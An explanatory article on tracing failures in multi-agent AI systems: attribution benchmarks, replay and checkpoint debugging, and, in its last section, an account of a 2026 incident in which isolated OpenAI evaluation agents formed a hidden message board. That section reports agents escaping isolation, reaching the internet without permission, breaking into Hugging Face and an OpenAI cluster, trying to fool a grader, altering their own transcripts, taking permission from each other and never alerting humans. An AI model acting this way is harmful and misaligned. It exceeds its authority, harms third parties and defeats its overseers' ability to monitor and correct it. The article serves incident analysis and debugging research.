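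A slightly wrong answer can still be useful. On Magentic-One's logs, the method that reads the whole log picked a step within five steps of the right one in 43% of cases, which could save a person a lot of reading. All three methods also correctly identified the agent that made decisive errors most often overall. A developer deciding which agent to improve may therefore get a good answer by combining results from many failures, even if the individual results are unreliable.

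In and colleagues argue that the low scores have more to do with the benchmark accepting only one right answer than with the models. They had models rank the steps of each run and compared the rankings with how many experts had marked each step. On Magentic-One's runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 out of a perfect 1, compared with 0.13 for random ranking. This is a different measure from finding one exact step. Combining the answers of three different models raised the score to as much as 0.50.

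### What agents had read

The Who&When benchmark records what agents wrote but not everything they received. Chen and colleagues found that a developer could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the benchmark's failures from the outputs alone. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, released in April 2026, also includes the full input to every step. To collect it, they placed a program between the agents and the language model to copy every request and reply.

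TraceElephant contains 220 failures from 380 runs. Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team for each task, produced 85 of them, and Magentic-One produced 91. The other 44 came from SWE-Agent, a single coding agent whose planning and tool-use parts the researchers treated as separate components. Three annotators first worked independently to identify the agent and step responsible for the failures. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. They then discussed the uncertain cases and settled them.

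In the main test, GPT-4o could list all the outputs and open the input and output of any step. It also had the right answer to the task, or the test results for coding tasks. It named the right agent in 65.9% of cases and the right step in 30.3%. Without the right answer, the figures fell to 59.1% and 26.1%. The researchers also removed parts of the trace, including the metadata, which describes the agents' configuration and the system's design:

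| Information in the trace | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

The rise from 17% to 30% is a gain of 13 percentage points, or 76% in relative terms, the figure Chen and colleagues report. Inputs matter because they show what information each agent had. If the shop's owner could see only outputs, agent B might seem to have ignored the new price format. B's inputs would show that it had received no information about the change, so the owner would look for missing communication instead of a fault in B.

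The researchers then let the method re-run parts of a failed task. It chose up to three suspected steps, replayed the run up to each one and altered the input to help the agent avoid the mistake. Accuracy rose only to 66.7% for the agent and 33.3% for the step, or about seven more correct steps out of 220. But the method watched just the next three steps, so it tested whether the agent's behaviour improved locally and not whether the group would have succeeded. (DoVer, another debugging system, also tests suspected causes by intervening in a run.)

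Mistakes early in a run were especially hard to find. In Magentic-One's runs, the method found 8% of the decisive steps in the early phase, 19% of those in the middle phase and 52% of those in the late phase. A bad plan may have no visible effect until another agent has done a lot of work based on it.

### Following an error as it spreads

Newer methods trace how information moves from one step to another. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a method called EMFA, which works as follows:

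1. Find the step where the failure becomes visible, such as a wrong final answer.
2. Link any two steps where the second uses information that the first produced.
3. Follow these links backwards from the visible failure. Then go through the linked steps in order and label where an error enters, spreads, changes or gets corrected.
4. Look separately for loops in which agents keep repeating work without making progress.
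5. Choose up to two suspects from the links and two from the loops, and ask a language model which repair would have prevented the failure.

EMFA doesn't re-run anything, so its last step depends on the model's judgment. DCFA also builds a map of links, but its rules are stricter: it links one step to a later one only if a model judges that the earlier step was both necessary and sufficient for the later one. After choosing a first suspect, it checks the neighbouring steps on the map.

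Both sets of researchers used Who&When. The table shows how often each method found the exact step:

| Method | Knew the right answer? | Magentic-One (58 failures) | Algorithm-designed groups (126 failures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | No | 4.2% | 19.1% |
| One step at a time, GPT-4o | No | 8.8% | 15.3% |
| DCFA, average of six models | Yes | 20.7% | 44.8% |
| EMFA, GPT-4o | No | 32.8% | 50.0% |

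The results for DCFA and EMFA are not directly comparable, because the methods used different models and only DCFA had access to the correct answer. EMFA identified the right agent in 74.1% of Magentic-One's failures and 66.7% of the other failures.

Tracing the spread of errors seems to account for much of EMFA's success. When Liao and colleagues kept only the suspects from loops, the method found the right step in 1.7% of Magentic-One's failures and 13.5% of the others. The full method beat an earlier one, which had reached 29.3% and 45.6%, by only about two correct answers out of 58 and five or six out of 126. EMFA also did worse with three newer open-weight models than with GPT-4o, perhaps because the researchers had designed its prompts around GPT-4o.

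Success on one benchmark may not carry over to another. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to attribute failures. It found 63.3% of the decisive steps in new runs from the benchmark it was trained on, but only 20.1% in Who&When. Its guesses were still useful as hints to a much larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, raising that model's accuracy on Who&When from 22.3% to 43.5%.

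The way researchers collect failures also affects the scores. A much larger benchmark, Who&When Pro, has 12,326 failures. According to *ReCast* (2026), its creators inserted one error into each of many successful runs and kept the runs that then failed. This makes the labels reliable, but it also means every failure has a single cause, so cases like the two faulty files can't occur. Inserted errors may also be easier to recognize. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found superficial clues to the answers in Who&When Pro. In AFTraj, which mixes inserted and natural errors, a simple program that read one turn at a time matched GPT-4.1 overall, doing better on the inserted errors and worse on the natural ones.

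### Agents that act at the same time

In Who&When and TraceElephant, only one agent or component acts at each step, so every run has a single order and it is clear which mistake came first. In the shop, A's change of format and B's work on the report are concurrent. Even if timestamps showed which came first, that would not make the earlier step more responsible for the failure.

Concurrency also causes problems for methods that rely on the order of the log. Jiang and colleagues' model treats each step as directly linked to the next, but if a log mixes the steps of three agents working at once, many neighbouring steps are unrelated. EMFA links the producers of information to its users, which suits such a log better. But if the log doesn't record that B read the order file, EMFA may miss the link between A's change and B's wrong report.

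In *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code, three coding agents that can start others to work alongside them. The researchers ran 354 tasks with and without this ability, then read complete records of runs and sorted the failures into 28 patterns in four categories: how the main agent divides up the task, how it controls the work, how it manages context, and how the agents share and merge what they produce. Failures in sharing and merging can be hard to pin on one agent. If two agents save different versions of the same file, the one that saves last overwrites the other's work, but it may have had no way to detect the other version. The main agent may be more to blame if it assigned the same file to both. An investigator can tell only if the log records the assignments as well as what each agent read.

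One case had no obvious faulty step. Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a program for processing biological sequences. After 17.5 minutes, the main agent assigned 22 commands to 20 workers and waited for all of them to finish, assuming they had up to two hours. Two workers reported back before the deadline, and the system stopped the other 18. The main agent never combined or tested the work, and the result passed only 92 of 440 tests. The missing commands included the one for transforming sequences, for which the assigned worker had written no code.

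That worker's transcript would show why the command was missing but not why nobody noticed. The main agent's decision to wait was probably the more important mistake, though waiting would have been sensible with a longer time limit. The run needed an earlier check on progress, but a search of the recorded steps can't identify that omission because the missing check isn't among them.

The timing of reports can also change the outcome. In one *Async-RBench* (2026) test, Claude Sonnet 5 and Kimi K2.5 had to recover data from a damaged database with help from other agents. Each model succeeded when the other agents' reports arrived together but failed in a run where they arrived separately. In the failed runs, both models opened the database before any report arrived and later filled in records based on assumptions. An error that follows an interruption may have had another cause, so comparing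 the two kinds of run is more informative than reading only the failed log.

These studies explain what can go wrong when agents work at the same time, but they don't measure how accurately anyone can trace a failure to an agent and step. Who&When and TraceElephant measure that accuracy only for agents that take turns. A method that finds half the decisive steps when agents take turns could do much worse when they work at the same time and are linked only by a shared store.

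### Whether sparse links make faults easier to isolate

When agents communicate a lot, one agent's error can spread through the group. Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *Beyond Individual Intelligence* that in tightly linked groups, a made-up fact or a misdirected message can set off a series of failures that hides the original cause. Sparse communication gives an error fewer ways to spread and leaves an investigator fewer steps to check.

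Suppose 16 agents have taken 100 steps each and a fault appears at agent B's last step. The number of steps that could have influenced it depends on what reached B:

| Information that reached B | Steps to check | Reading time at 30 seconds a step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from other agents | 100 | 50 minutes |
| One file, which A saved at its 40th step without having read anything from the others | 140 | 1 hour 10 minutes |
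| Frequent messages from everyone | Nearly 1,600 | About 13 hours |

Zhang and colleagues' results offer some evidence that searching a shorter list of steps helps. When GPT-4o first chose an agent from the whole log and then searched only that agent's steps, its step accuracy on Magentic-One's failures rose from 7.9% to 12.3%. But none of these benchmarks compares the same group of agents with many and with few communication links, so there is no direct measurement of how much sparse communication helps.

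The shorter list contains the cause only if the log records every link, such as B reading A's file. The owner also has to know whose work failed first. Testing each agent's work separately can show this when the fault lies within one part, but in the shop every separate test passed.

Mismatches like the one in the shop are common in agent software. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) analysed 385 faults from 40 software projects. The most common root cause, at 28%, was data that did not have the structure another part of the software required. They also found that weak error handling and limited logging often hid the causes of simple mistakes. Most of these faults were in the software used to build and run agents, so the 28% doesn't show how often agents misunderstand one another. But the findings suggest that a group with few links between agents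 still needs a good record of the data that passes through those links. If the shop's log showed that B had last read the order file before A changed its format, the owner could find the mismatch by comparing two versions of the file.

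## Rewinding and re-running a group to test a repair

Reading a trace can only suggest what went wrong. To test a suspicion, an operator can return the group to an earlier moment, change one thing and see whether the outcome improves. This requires a *checkpoint*, a saved state from which an agent or a group can restart. Suppose the owner of the online shop suspects that the trouble began when agent A switched to cents without telling anyone. The test has five steps:

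1. While the group runs, the harness regularly saves each agent's transcript and settings, the shared files and any undelivered messages.
2. The owner restores the last checkpoint from before A changed the format.
3. The owner changes one thing, for example by adding "tell the other agents before you change a file format" to A's instructions.
4. The agents carry on from there.
5. The owner compares the new report and refunds with the correct amounts, and with the results of re-runs in which nothing changed.

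If nobody saved a checkpoint at the right moment, a good log can be used instead. The logging system in *Repair or Resample?* restarts the group from the beginning but answers each request to a model or tool from the log, after checking that the request matches the recorded one. At the chosen step it applies the repair, and from then on the model and tools respond live. In a test on 536 failed runs, starting the whole task again reproduced the same failure only 68% of the time. In the other cases, the failure disappeared or turned into a different one. Replaying the recorded part first reproduced the same failure 81% of the time.

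### Why one successful re-run proves little

A language model's output varies between runs even at a "temperature" of zero, the setting at which it always picks the most probable next token. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) explains that a provider's servers process requests in batches, and that batch size affects how the arithmetic is rounded. A group that failed once may therefore succeed on a second attempt without any repair.

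Suppose a restarted group succeeds 30% of the time when nobody changes anything. A useless edit tested once will then seem to work 30% of the time. If the operator tests three useless edits once each, the chance that at least one seems to work is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%.

The remedy is to run the group several times with the change and several times without it, always from the same checkpoint. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) did this with single agents that handled orders and refunds for a simulated online retailer. A second model read each failed run and proposed one replacement action. The agent then continued five times from the replacement and five times from its original action. The difference between the two success rates measures the effect of the repair.

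In one run, the agent had sent a customer an incomplete email about compensation for late deliveries. Different models proposed different repairs:

| Replacement action | Successes with it | Successes with the original action |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the email (step 43) | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Look up a particular order (step 34) | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Refund a different amount (step 42) | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

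The last change did harm, since the agent usually recovered from that point when left alone. Without the unchanged runs for comparison, the change would have looked useless rather than harmful.

With only ten runs, these results could still be luck. If rewriting the email had no effect, the six successes in the first row would fall at random among the ten runs, and would include all five changed runs about 2.4% of the time. In the second row, all three successes would fall among the changed runs 8.3% of the time by chance. An operator who tries dozens of edits should expect a few to look this good by luck.

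Across 62 failures, agents that repeated their original action at a randomly chosen step succeeded 27.7% of the time, so they often recovered without a repair. Repairs proposed by the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51 percentage points over the unchanged runs.

Re-running a group from an early step can also mislead, because the agents repeat every later step too. Suppose step 2 is harmless, but at step 5 an agent makes a fatal choice 60% of the time. Re-running from step 2 succeeds 40% of the time, which might suggest that step 2 was at fault. Shah therefore looks for the *last* step at which deciding again still improves the outcome. In this example that is step 5, because re-running from step 5 also succeeds 40% of the time and re-running from step 6 never succeeds.

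If a failure needs two mistakes, Shah's method averages what each step contributes when combined with different sets of other steps. This avoids the problem with DCFA, which assigned blame differently depending on the order in which it corrected the steps. In a simulated failure of this kind, Shah's method gave the two mistakes almost equal shares of the blame, 0.44 and 0.45.

If costs are spread evenly over a run, testing one repair with ten re-runs from the halfway point costs as much as five complete runs. For a project like Carlini's compiler, which cost just under $20,000, that would be about $100,000. Stopping each re-run after a few steps, as Chen and colleagues did, saves money but doesn't show how the repair affects the final outcome.

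### Editing messages by hand

For *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Epperson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) interviewed five Microsoft developers experienced with groups of agents. The developers found it tiring to read logs of 50 to more than 100 long messages. They had no good way to interrupt a group that was going wrong and return it to the last point where it was making progress. To test even a small change in an agent's settings, they had to restart the whole job.

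The researchers then built AGDebugger, which saves the state of every agent before the group processes each message. A user can pause the group, step through its messages one at a time, send a new message, or return to an earlier one and edit it. Each edit starts a new branch of the conversation, and AGDebugger keeps the old one for comparison. The restored state is only approximate. For a web-browsing agent, AGDebugger restores the page address and the position on the page, but not the state of programs running in the page or on the website's servers.

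Fourteen people tried AGDebugger on two questions that the Magentic-One group had answered wrongly. Six of them looked for the errors, once with the full version and once with a version that couldn't reset or edit messages. They described the errors equally well with both, though five preferred the full version. Finding errors was still slow, and participants typically spent about 10 of their 15 minutes reading before they made an edit.

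The other eight received a list of the known errors and had 30 minutes to steer the group to the correct answer. They made 24 edits of three kinds:

- *More specific instructions* (14 edits). One question concerned the New York Yankees baseball player with the most walks in 1977. Instead of telling the browsing agent to find that player, a participant told it to sort the table by walks and use the first row.
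- *Simpler instructions* (5 edits). Another participant asked only for the player's name and left the second half of the question for later.
- *A different plan* (5 edits). A third suggested that the agents look for the statistics with a Python program.

Only two of the eight participants got the exact answer. Both had edited an early message, one to change the plan and the other to simplify it. Participants gave the reset function an average score of 4.9 out of 5, but they often couldn't tell whether an edit had worked, because the model's responses varied even without edits and a changed line late in a long conversation may have little influence. Some edits failed because the participant didn't know how an agent worked. For example, the browsing agent could take only one action per instruction, so it couldn't follow a request to visit three websites. Nobody changed an agent's settings,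 apparently for fear of breaking something.

AGDebugger also left users to repeat a successful edit themselves to check that it hadn't worked by luck. The study shows that developers want to rewind a group and will use the function, but not that it helps them repair more failures.

### Automating the test

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *DoVer*, adapted AGDebugger so that a language model could do the debugging. Their system works in four stages:

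1. It divides the failed run into *trials*. A new trial begins whenever the agents make a new plan or substantially revise the old one.
2. For each trial, the model names the agent and step it suspects and gives a reason.
3. The model writes a correction, which either changes the orchestrator's instruction to an agent or revises the plan.
4. The system restores the group to that step, applies the correction and runs the rest three times.

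A suspicion counts as *validated* if at least two of the three runs succeed. It counts as *refuted* if at least two runs follow the correction but make little or no progress, and as *partly validated* if they make substantial progress but fewer than two succeed. Everything else is *inconclusive*, usually because the agents did not follow the correction.

The first three rows below are about Magentic-One, and the last is about MathChat, a group of agents that solves math problems. AssistantBench and GAIA are sets of questions that require agents to find information, often on the web.

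| Failed tasks | Corrected runs that succeeded | Validated | Partly validated | Refuted | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AssistantBench | 17.6% | 15% | 4% | 14% | 67% |
| GAIA, all levels | 17.6% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 58% |
| GAIA, easiest level | 27.5% | 35% | 13% | 24% | 29% |
| GSMPlus (school mathematics) | 49.0% | – | – | – | – |

In one refuted case, the debugging model attributed the failure to the browsing agent not finding a file. The correction was to open the file, which the agent had already done, and the task still failed. In an inconclusive case, the correction was to jump to the end of an article, but the agent had no tool for this and scrolled down only one screen. After the researchers added the missing tool and improved the handling of PDF files, the system repaired three previously inconclusive cases. A failed repair can therefore reveal a missing capability that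 better instructions would not fix.

Ma and colleagues also found that different interventions can repair the same failure. Agents often try several plans in one run, and each plan can contain its own mistake, so correcting any one of them may be enough. They reviewed 29 of the GAIA failures in Who&When and considered the labelled step uncertain in 14, often for this reason. In the late-delivery case, too, rewriting the email and looking up an order both seemed to help. A successful re-run therefore shows that a repair is sufficient, but not that it corrected the only cause.

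The repair rates need some caution. The debugging model had the correct answer when it wrote its corrections, though its instructions told it not to reveal the answer to the agents. Ma and colleagues also don't report how often the groups would have succeeded without a correction. Huang, Narechania and Sinha (2026), in *MASIF*, made that comparison for several groups, restarting failed runs at small errors with and without correcting them:

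| Group and questions | Success without a correction | Success with a correction |
|---|---|---|
| MathChat, GSMPlus | 42.1% | 49.4% |
| MathChat, MMLU (exam questions) | 1.0% | 42.0% |
| MetaGPT, MMLU | 1.0% | 47.2% |
| Magentic-One, GAIA | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| MrlX, BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 9.5% | 5.8% |

On GSMPlus, a simple restart did almost as well as a correction, so luck may account for much of DoVer's 49%. The two studies used different failed runs and partly different models, so we can't subtract one figure from the other. On GAIA, restarts alone rarely helped, so luck is a less likely explanation for DoVer's results there. *Repair or Resample?* also supports targeted repairs, since up to three complete new attempts fixed at most 6.9% of failures, while one intervention at a suspicious step fixed 20%.

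Adding checkpoints to MathChat took one engineer a few days and about a thousand lines of code. MathChat was a relatively easy case because its agents took turns and had no lasting files or websites to restore. Ma and colleagues did not test agents that act at the same time.

### How messages can force other agents back

When agents take turns, the harness can save all of them between two messages. Agents that run at the same time may save their checkpoints independently, and then returning one agent to a checkpoint can force others back too. Consider two agents:

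1. B sends message m1 to A.
2. A receives m1, saves a checkpoint and sends message m2 to B.
3. B receives m2 and saves a checkpoint.
4. A fails.

The operator returns A to its checkpoint. At that point A had not yet sent m2, but B's checkpoint includes receiving m2, so the two states don't form a consistent cut. B has to go back to its only earlier state, its start. Now B has not yet sent m1, but A's checkpoint includes receiving m1, so A has to go back to its start as well, and neither agent can use the checkpoint it saved.

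Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, call this the *domino effect*. It depends on which messages the agents exchanged:

| Messages | A restarts from | B restarts from |
|---|---|---|
| m1 and m2 | Its start | Its start |
| m2 only | Its checkpoint | Its start |
| m1 only | Its checkpoint | Its checkpoint |
| None | Its checkpoint | Its checkpoint |

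A would keep its checkpoint if m1 had not been sent, and both agents would keep theirs if m2 had not been sent. Sparse communication therefore makes a group easier to rewind. In a group of 16 agents, if only one other agent has received anything from A since A's last checkpoint, and that agent has passed nothing on, the operator needs to restore two agents instead of all 16.

Groups that exchange many messages can also avoid the domino effect by coordinating their checkpoints, for example with Chandy and Lamport's snapshot algorithm, so that the saved states are always consistent with each other. They can also log their messages. Johnson and Zwaenepoel proved in *Recovery in Distributed Systems Using Optimistic Message Logging and Checkpointing* that the domino effect cannot occur if the system eventually logs all messages. In the example, the harness could use a log to replay B from its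 start until just before m2 arrived. B would send the same m1, so A could keep its checkpoint.

This works only if the replay reproduces the original behaviour exactly. For a language-model agent, the harness has to log the model's outputs as well as the messages, because the model might write something different if run again. Even then, a log helps less with testing a repair than with recovering from a crash. After a crash, A can replay its recorded steps and send the same m2, so B loses no work. After a repair, A may send a different m2 or none, and B has to redo everything it did after receiving the original m2.

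### What an operator can't rewind

A checkpoint restores only what the harness saved. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes a common type that saves the conversation, the agent's memory and its progress through the task, but not its working files. If the operator restores such a checkpoint, the agent may find files written after the checkpoint that it has no record of. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the conversation and the environment together. It also lets the agent keep information from earlier attempts, which helps it recover but would spoil a controlled test, because the agent would no longer start from the same state each time.

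Traces of an abandoned attempt can remain even on the server that runs the model. To save time, servers keep intermediate results for text they have already processed. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that leftover results changed the model's decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the discarded text was no longer in the request. Rebuilding the stored results solved the problem in every case.

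Actions in the outside world are harder to reverse. Restoring C to a point before it issued a refund removes the refund from C's transcript, so C may pay the customer again. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) restored an agent to a point just before it had made a payment through a simulated bank. The agent paid a second time in all 10 trials, compared with no duplicate payments in 10 trials without a restore. The bank could recognize a repeated request by its reference number, but the agent wrote a new number each time. Users and developers have reported related problems in all 12 agent frameworks the researchers surveyed. In one, the coding tool Cursor, undoing one agent's work also reverted the work of unrelated agents.

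| Event | What remains after a rewind | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| An agent sent an email | The recipient still has it | Send a correction |
| An agent bought something or paid a refund | The money has moved, and the agent may pay again | Reverse the payment, and give the agent the recorded receipt instead of letting it repeat the payment |
| A website changed | The agent sees a different page from before | Show the agent saved copies of the pages it visited |
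| An agent read a shared file and nobody recorded it | The agent keeps information from the abandoned attempt | Restore every agent that could have read the file |

Each remedy has limits. A *compensating action* offsets an earlier one, but *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that compensating for one agent's action may require coordinating with the others if several have acted in the meantime. Saved web pages help only until the repaired agent opens a page that the original run never visited. It then needs the live site, which may have changed since the failure. Alternating the changed and unchanged re-runs at least exposes both to similar conditions.

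Unrecorded reads reduce the advantage of sparse communication. Suppose B reads the order file after A switches from dollars to cents, and converts its report to match. The owner then restores A and the file to the moment before the switch, and tells A to keep using dollars. If the log doesn't record B's read, the owner may see no reason to restore B, whose program still expects cents. The report will be wrong again, and the owner may reject a repair that would have worked.

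Some systems block a rewind when it would be unsafe. *DART* (2026) describes one that searches for the latest checkpoint that meets two conditions. Restoring it must not invalidate finished work that depends on the failed step, and must not rewind past an action that the system's rules treat as irreversible. If no checkpoint qualifies, the system rejects the rollback. This protects a live group but can leave the operator unable to test a repair by rewinding.

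It is safer to test repairs on a copy of the group with simulated services, as Canale and Soulis did. The shop's owner could copy the order file, connect the three agents to a fake payment service and repeat the test as often as needed. But the result would be only as reliable as the simulation. The shop's own tests passed because they used sample files in the old format, and a copy made from those files would hide the same fault.

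## How isolated OpenAI agents formed a hidden group in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents that it intended to keep isolated from each other, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate. Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Roughly 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

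The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and use weaknesses in software. Each had its own task and its own *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

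All the sandboxes could install software from the same internal service, and agents discovered that they could leave notes there for others to read, although nobody had designed it for that. On a shared message board like this, 1,200 agents can each update all the others with a total of 1,200 posts, instead of about 1.44 million direct messages.

Between July 11 and 13, agents used previously unknown software flaws and login credentials they had found exposed online to enter parts of Hugging Face's systems and copy private code and data. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until July 20, although its staff had been seeing signs of the hidden group since May.

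### What OpenAI saw, and when

The first known note dates from May 12, when an agent in a training run lacked a file it needed. It wrote, "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents began to find such notes and add their own, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident. Someone who read only the first agent's transcript would have seen a request for a file but could not have known that other agents would answer it.

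| Date | What people at OpenAI learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the board, and saw agents reach the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage remained unaware of the board |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board | On-call staff let the evaluation continue |
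| July 5 | Responders to an outage found that someone had gained administrator control of the software service | They rebuilt the service, and evaluations resumed on July 7 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to the software service | Responders began stopping the evaluations |
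| July 20 | Evidence from both companies matched | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved |

Like the shop's agents, OpenAI's staff each knew only part of what was happening. The June responders recognized that agents were using a message board, but eight days later the leaders handling the outage did not know the board existed, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They treated the outage as a break-in to one service, closed the route the agents had used, and rebuilt the service, which also happened to erase the board. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company believed it had fixed the problem.

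By July 8, agents had found another way to leave notes in the rebuilt service. Anyone who had connected the May and June sightings with the outage would have had reason to expect this, because removing one board did not change the agents' reasons for using one.

The link to Hugging Face was *distributed knowledge*, because each company held only part of the evidence. On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion, and it had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation.

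After the July 19 alert, responders took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the evaluations. In that time, agents gained administrator control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Some of these agents ran on a different model and had regained access using material that earlier agents had left. A shared store can therefore keep a group's work going after its original members have stopped.

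### A common cause that single transcripts hid

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from these 198. A previously unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700.

A single transcript shows one agent failing at one task. The task may be too hard for that agent, the agent may have made a mistake, or the task may have no solution. Someone had to compare the board's topics with the results of many earlier attempts at each task to see that the agents on the board shared a problem. OpenAI published that comparison only after the attack.

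An unsolved task may still be possible. METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the weakness the task specifies. That is more than 22%, perhaps because models sometimes reached the right answer another way.

The agents also wrongly believed that OpenAI's scoring program checked how they obtained their answers. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the expected answers without doing the tasks, and they could have passed by submitting them. But some agents had read a published description of the test and concluded that the program would check their methods as well as their answers. This belief spread on the board, and much of the group's later work went into finding out how to fool the nonexistent check.

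Agents attacked Hugging Face mainly because they hoped to find information about the scoring there. METR had an AI system classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest period. It labelled 97 as wanting information about the scoring program or access to it, and 25 as following an assignment or a division of labour. The categories overlapped, and METR had no time to check the labels carefully. If the agents had remained isolated, one agent's misreading would have wasted only its own run.

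METR found that agents also altered the record of their own actions in about 7% of the transcripts, usually in small tests of how they might deceive the scoring program. Its searches found little evidence that agents were trying to hide from people, though it can't rule out that it missed more careful attempts.

### Assignments, vetoes and quarrels

Three hours after the first message on the main board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages there. The agent that started the board had asked for help with a task it considered impossible. About ten hours later, another agent with the same task and a much larger budget arrived, and the first agent handed over its notes.

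The newcomer complained of "too many duplicate efforts" and began handing out work. While active, it sent about 10% of the assignments on the board, and agents that accepted one often delegated parts of it to others. METR checked 30 randomly chosen transcripts and found that nine of the agents had received work traceable to this coordinator. Other agents took charge of the attack on Hugging Face. Some agents specialized in finding credentials, some built shared tools, and some recruited volunteers.

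The recruiters looked for agents that had almost used up their budgets and asked them to try experiments that could end their runs. Several volunteers crashed. METR judges that, partly because of such experiments, the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have. But by July 13 the group had not found a general way to fool the scoring program, and METR could not tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction.

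The agents invented rules as they needed them. They marked shared files with an owner and used "HOLD" to ask others to wait and "VETO" to block a plan. In one case, a file that a team needed disappeared and its owner did not respond. Another agent had a copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write the file. It announced a countdown, received no veto and restored the file. When the owner returned, it thanked the agent for taking over, held back its own changes and monitored the result.

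Reading the board became a burden as it filled up. On July 9, one agent noted that the main list of messages took up 14 megabytes, and agents later set up separate mailboxes. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name, 19 agents adopted digital signatures and sent 429 signed messages by the end of July 13. At least one agent trusted a signature without checking it.

The rules often failed. One agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky plan, then treated their silence as consent. Another kept filling a shared queue and ignored requests to pause. Some agents noticed that their sandboxes had restarted in two waves and decided that the restarts were periodic. They persuaded others to hurry their plans before the next restart, but none came when they had predicted.

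Agents also treated one another as a source of permission. One paused because running code on Hugging Face's systems would be unauthorized, then went ahead after another agent wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. OpenAI quotes other agents that refused to join, and one agent vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. But refusals were rare. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part. METR found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did.

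At about 01:30 UTC on July 12, many agents stopped running at once, including all 11 that METR identified as the most important coordinators of the attack. Activity then fell sharply. METR suspects that some outside process ended the runs but doesn't know which. OpenAI had not yet discovered the attack, so this can't have been a deliberate response to it.

### Reconstructing the group afterwards

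The investigators had to reconstruct the activity of a group that was never supposed to exist. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits, and their understanding changed as OpenAI gave them more data. They started with about 80 transcripts and had about 285 by the second visit. These came from searches for signs of the intrusion, and OpenAI later estimated that they covered only about 30% of the relevant agent activity. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main board, which brought the total to about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators learned only then that agents had successfully altered some of their transcripts.

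They also had 1.2 million entries from the board. Most were fragments of files, because agents had to split a file across hundreds or thousands of entries. Reassembled, the entries contained about 63,000 messages and 6,000 files.

To check for missing transcripts, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They found the exact action for 93 and a likely author for six more. They concluded that they had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that these transcripts covered only a little over 90% of the activity because many were incomplete.

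The transcripts showed roughly when each run began and ended, but not when each action took place. The investigators therefore looked for moments when an agent had seen the current time, for example after asking its computer for the date, and estimated the times in between. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and predicting them from the others. Half the predictions were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, though the worst was about nine hours off. The test favoured parts of the transcripts with many known times, so errors elsewhere are probably larger.

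People could not have read all 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. Even if each held only one million tokens, or about 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours. The investigators instead relied on agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of computing that OpenAI provided free.

These AI analysts produced more than a thousand pages and made many mistakes. One overlooked a large part of the data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to accept the point of view of the agents they studied. In one case, an analyst did not make clear that an agent had written a misleading description to make a malicious change to Hugging Face's code look harmless. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and METR could not rule out that it sometimes misled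 the investigators on purpose. The main counts are probably sound because the investigators checked them in several ways, but METR warns that its accounts of individual episodes may contain errors it missed.

### Weighing the explanations

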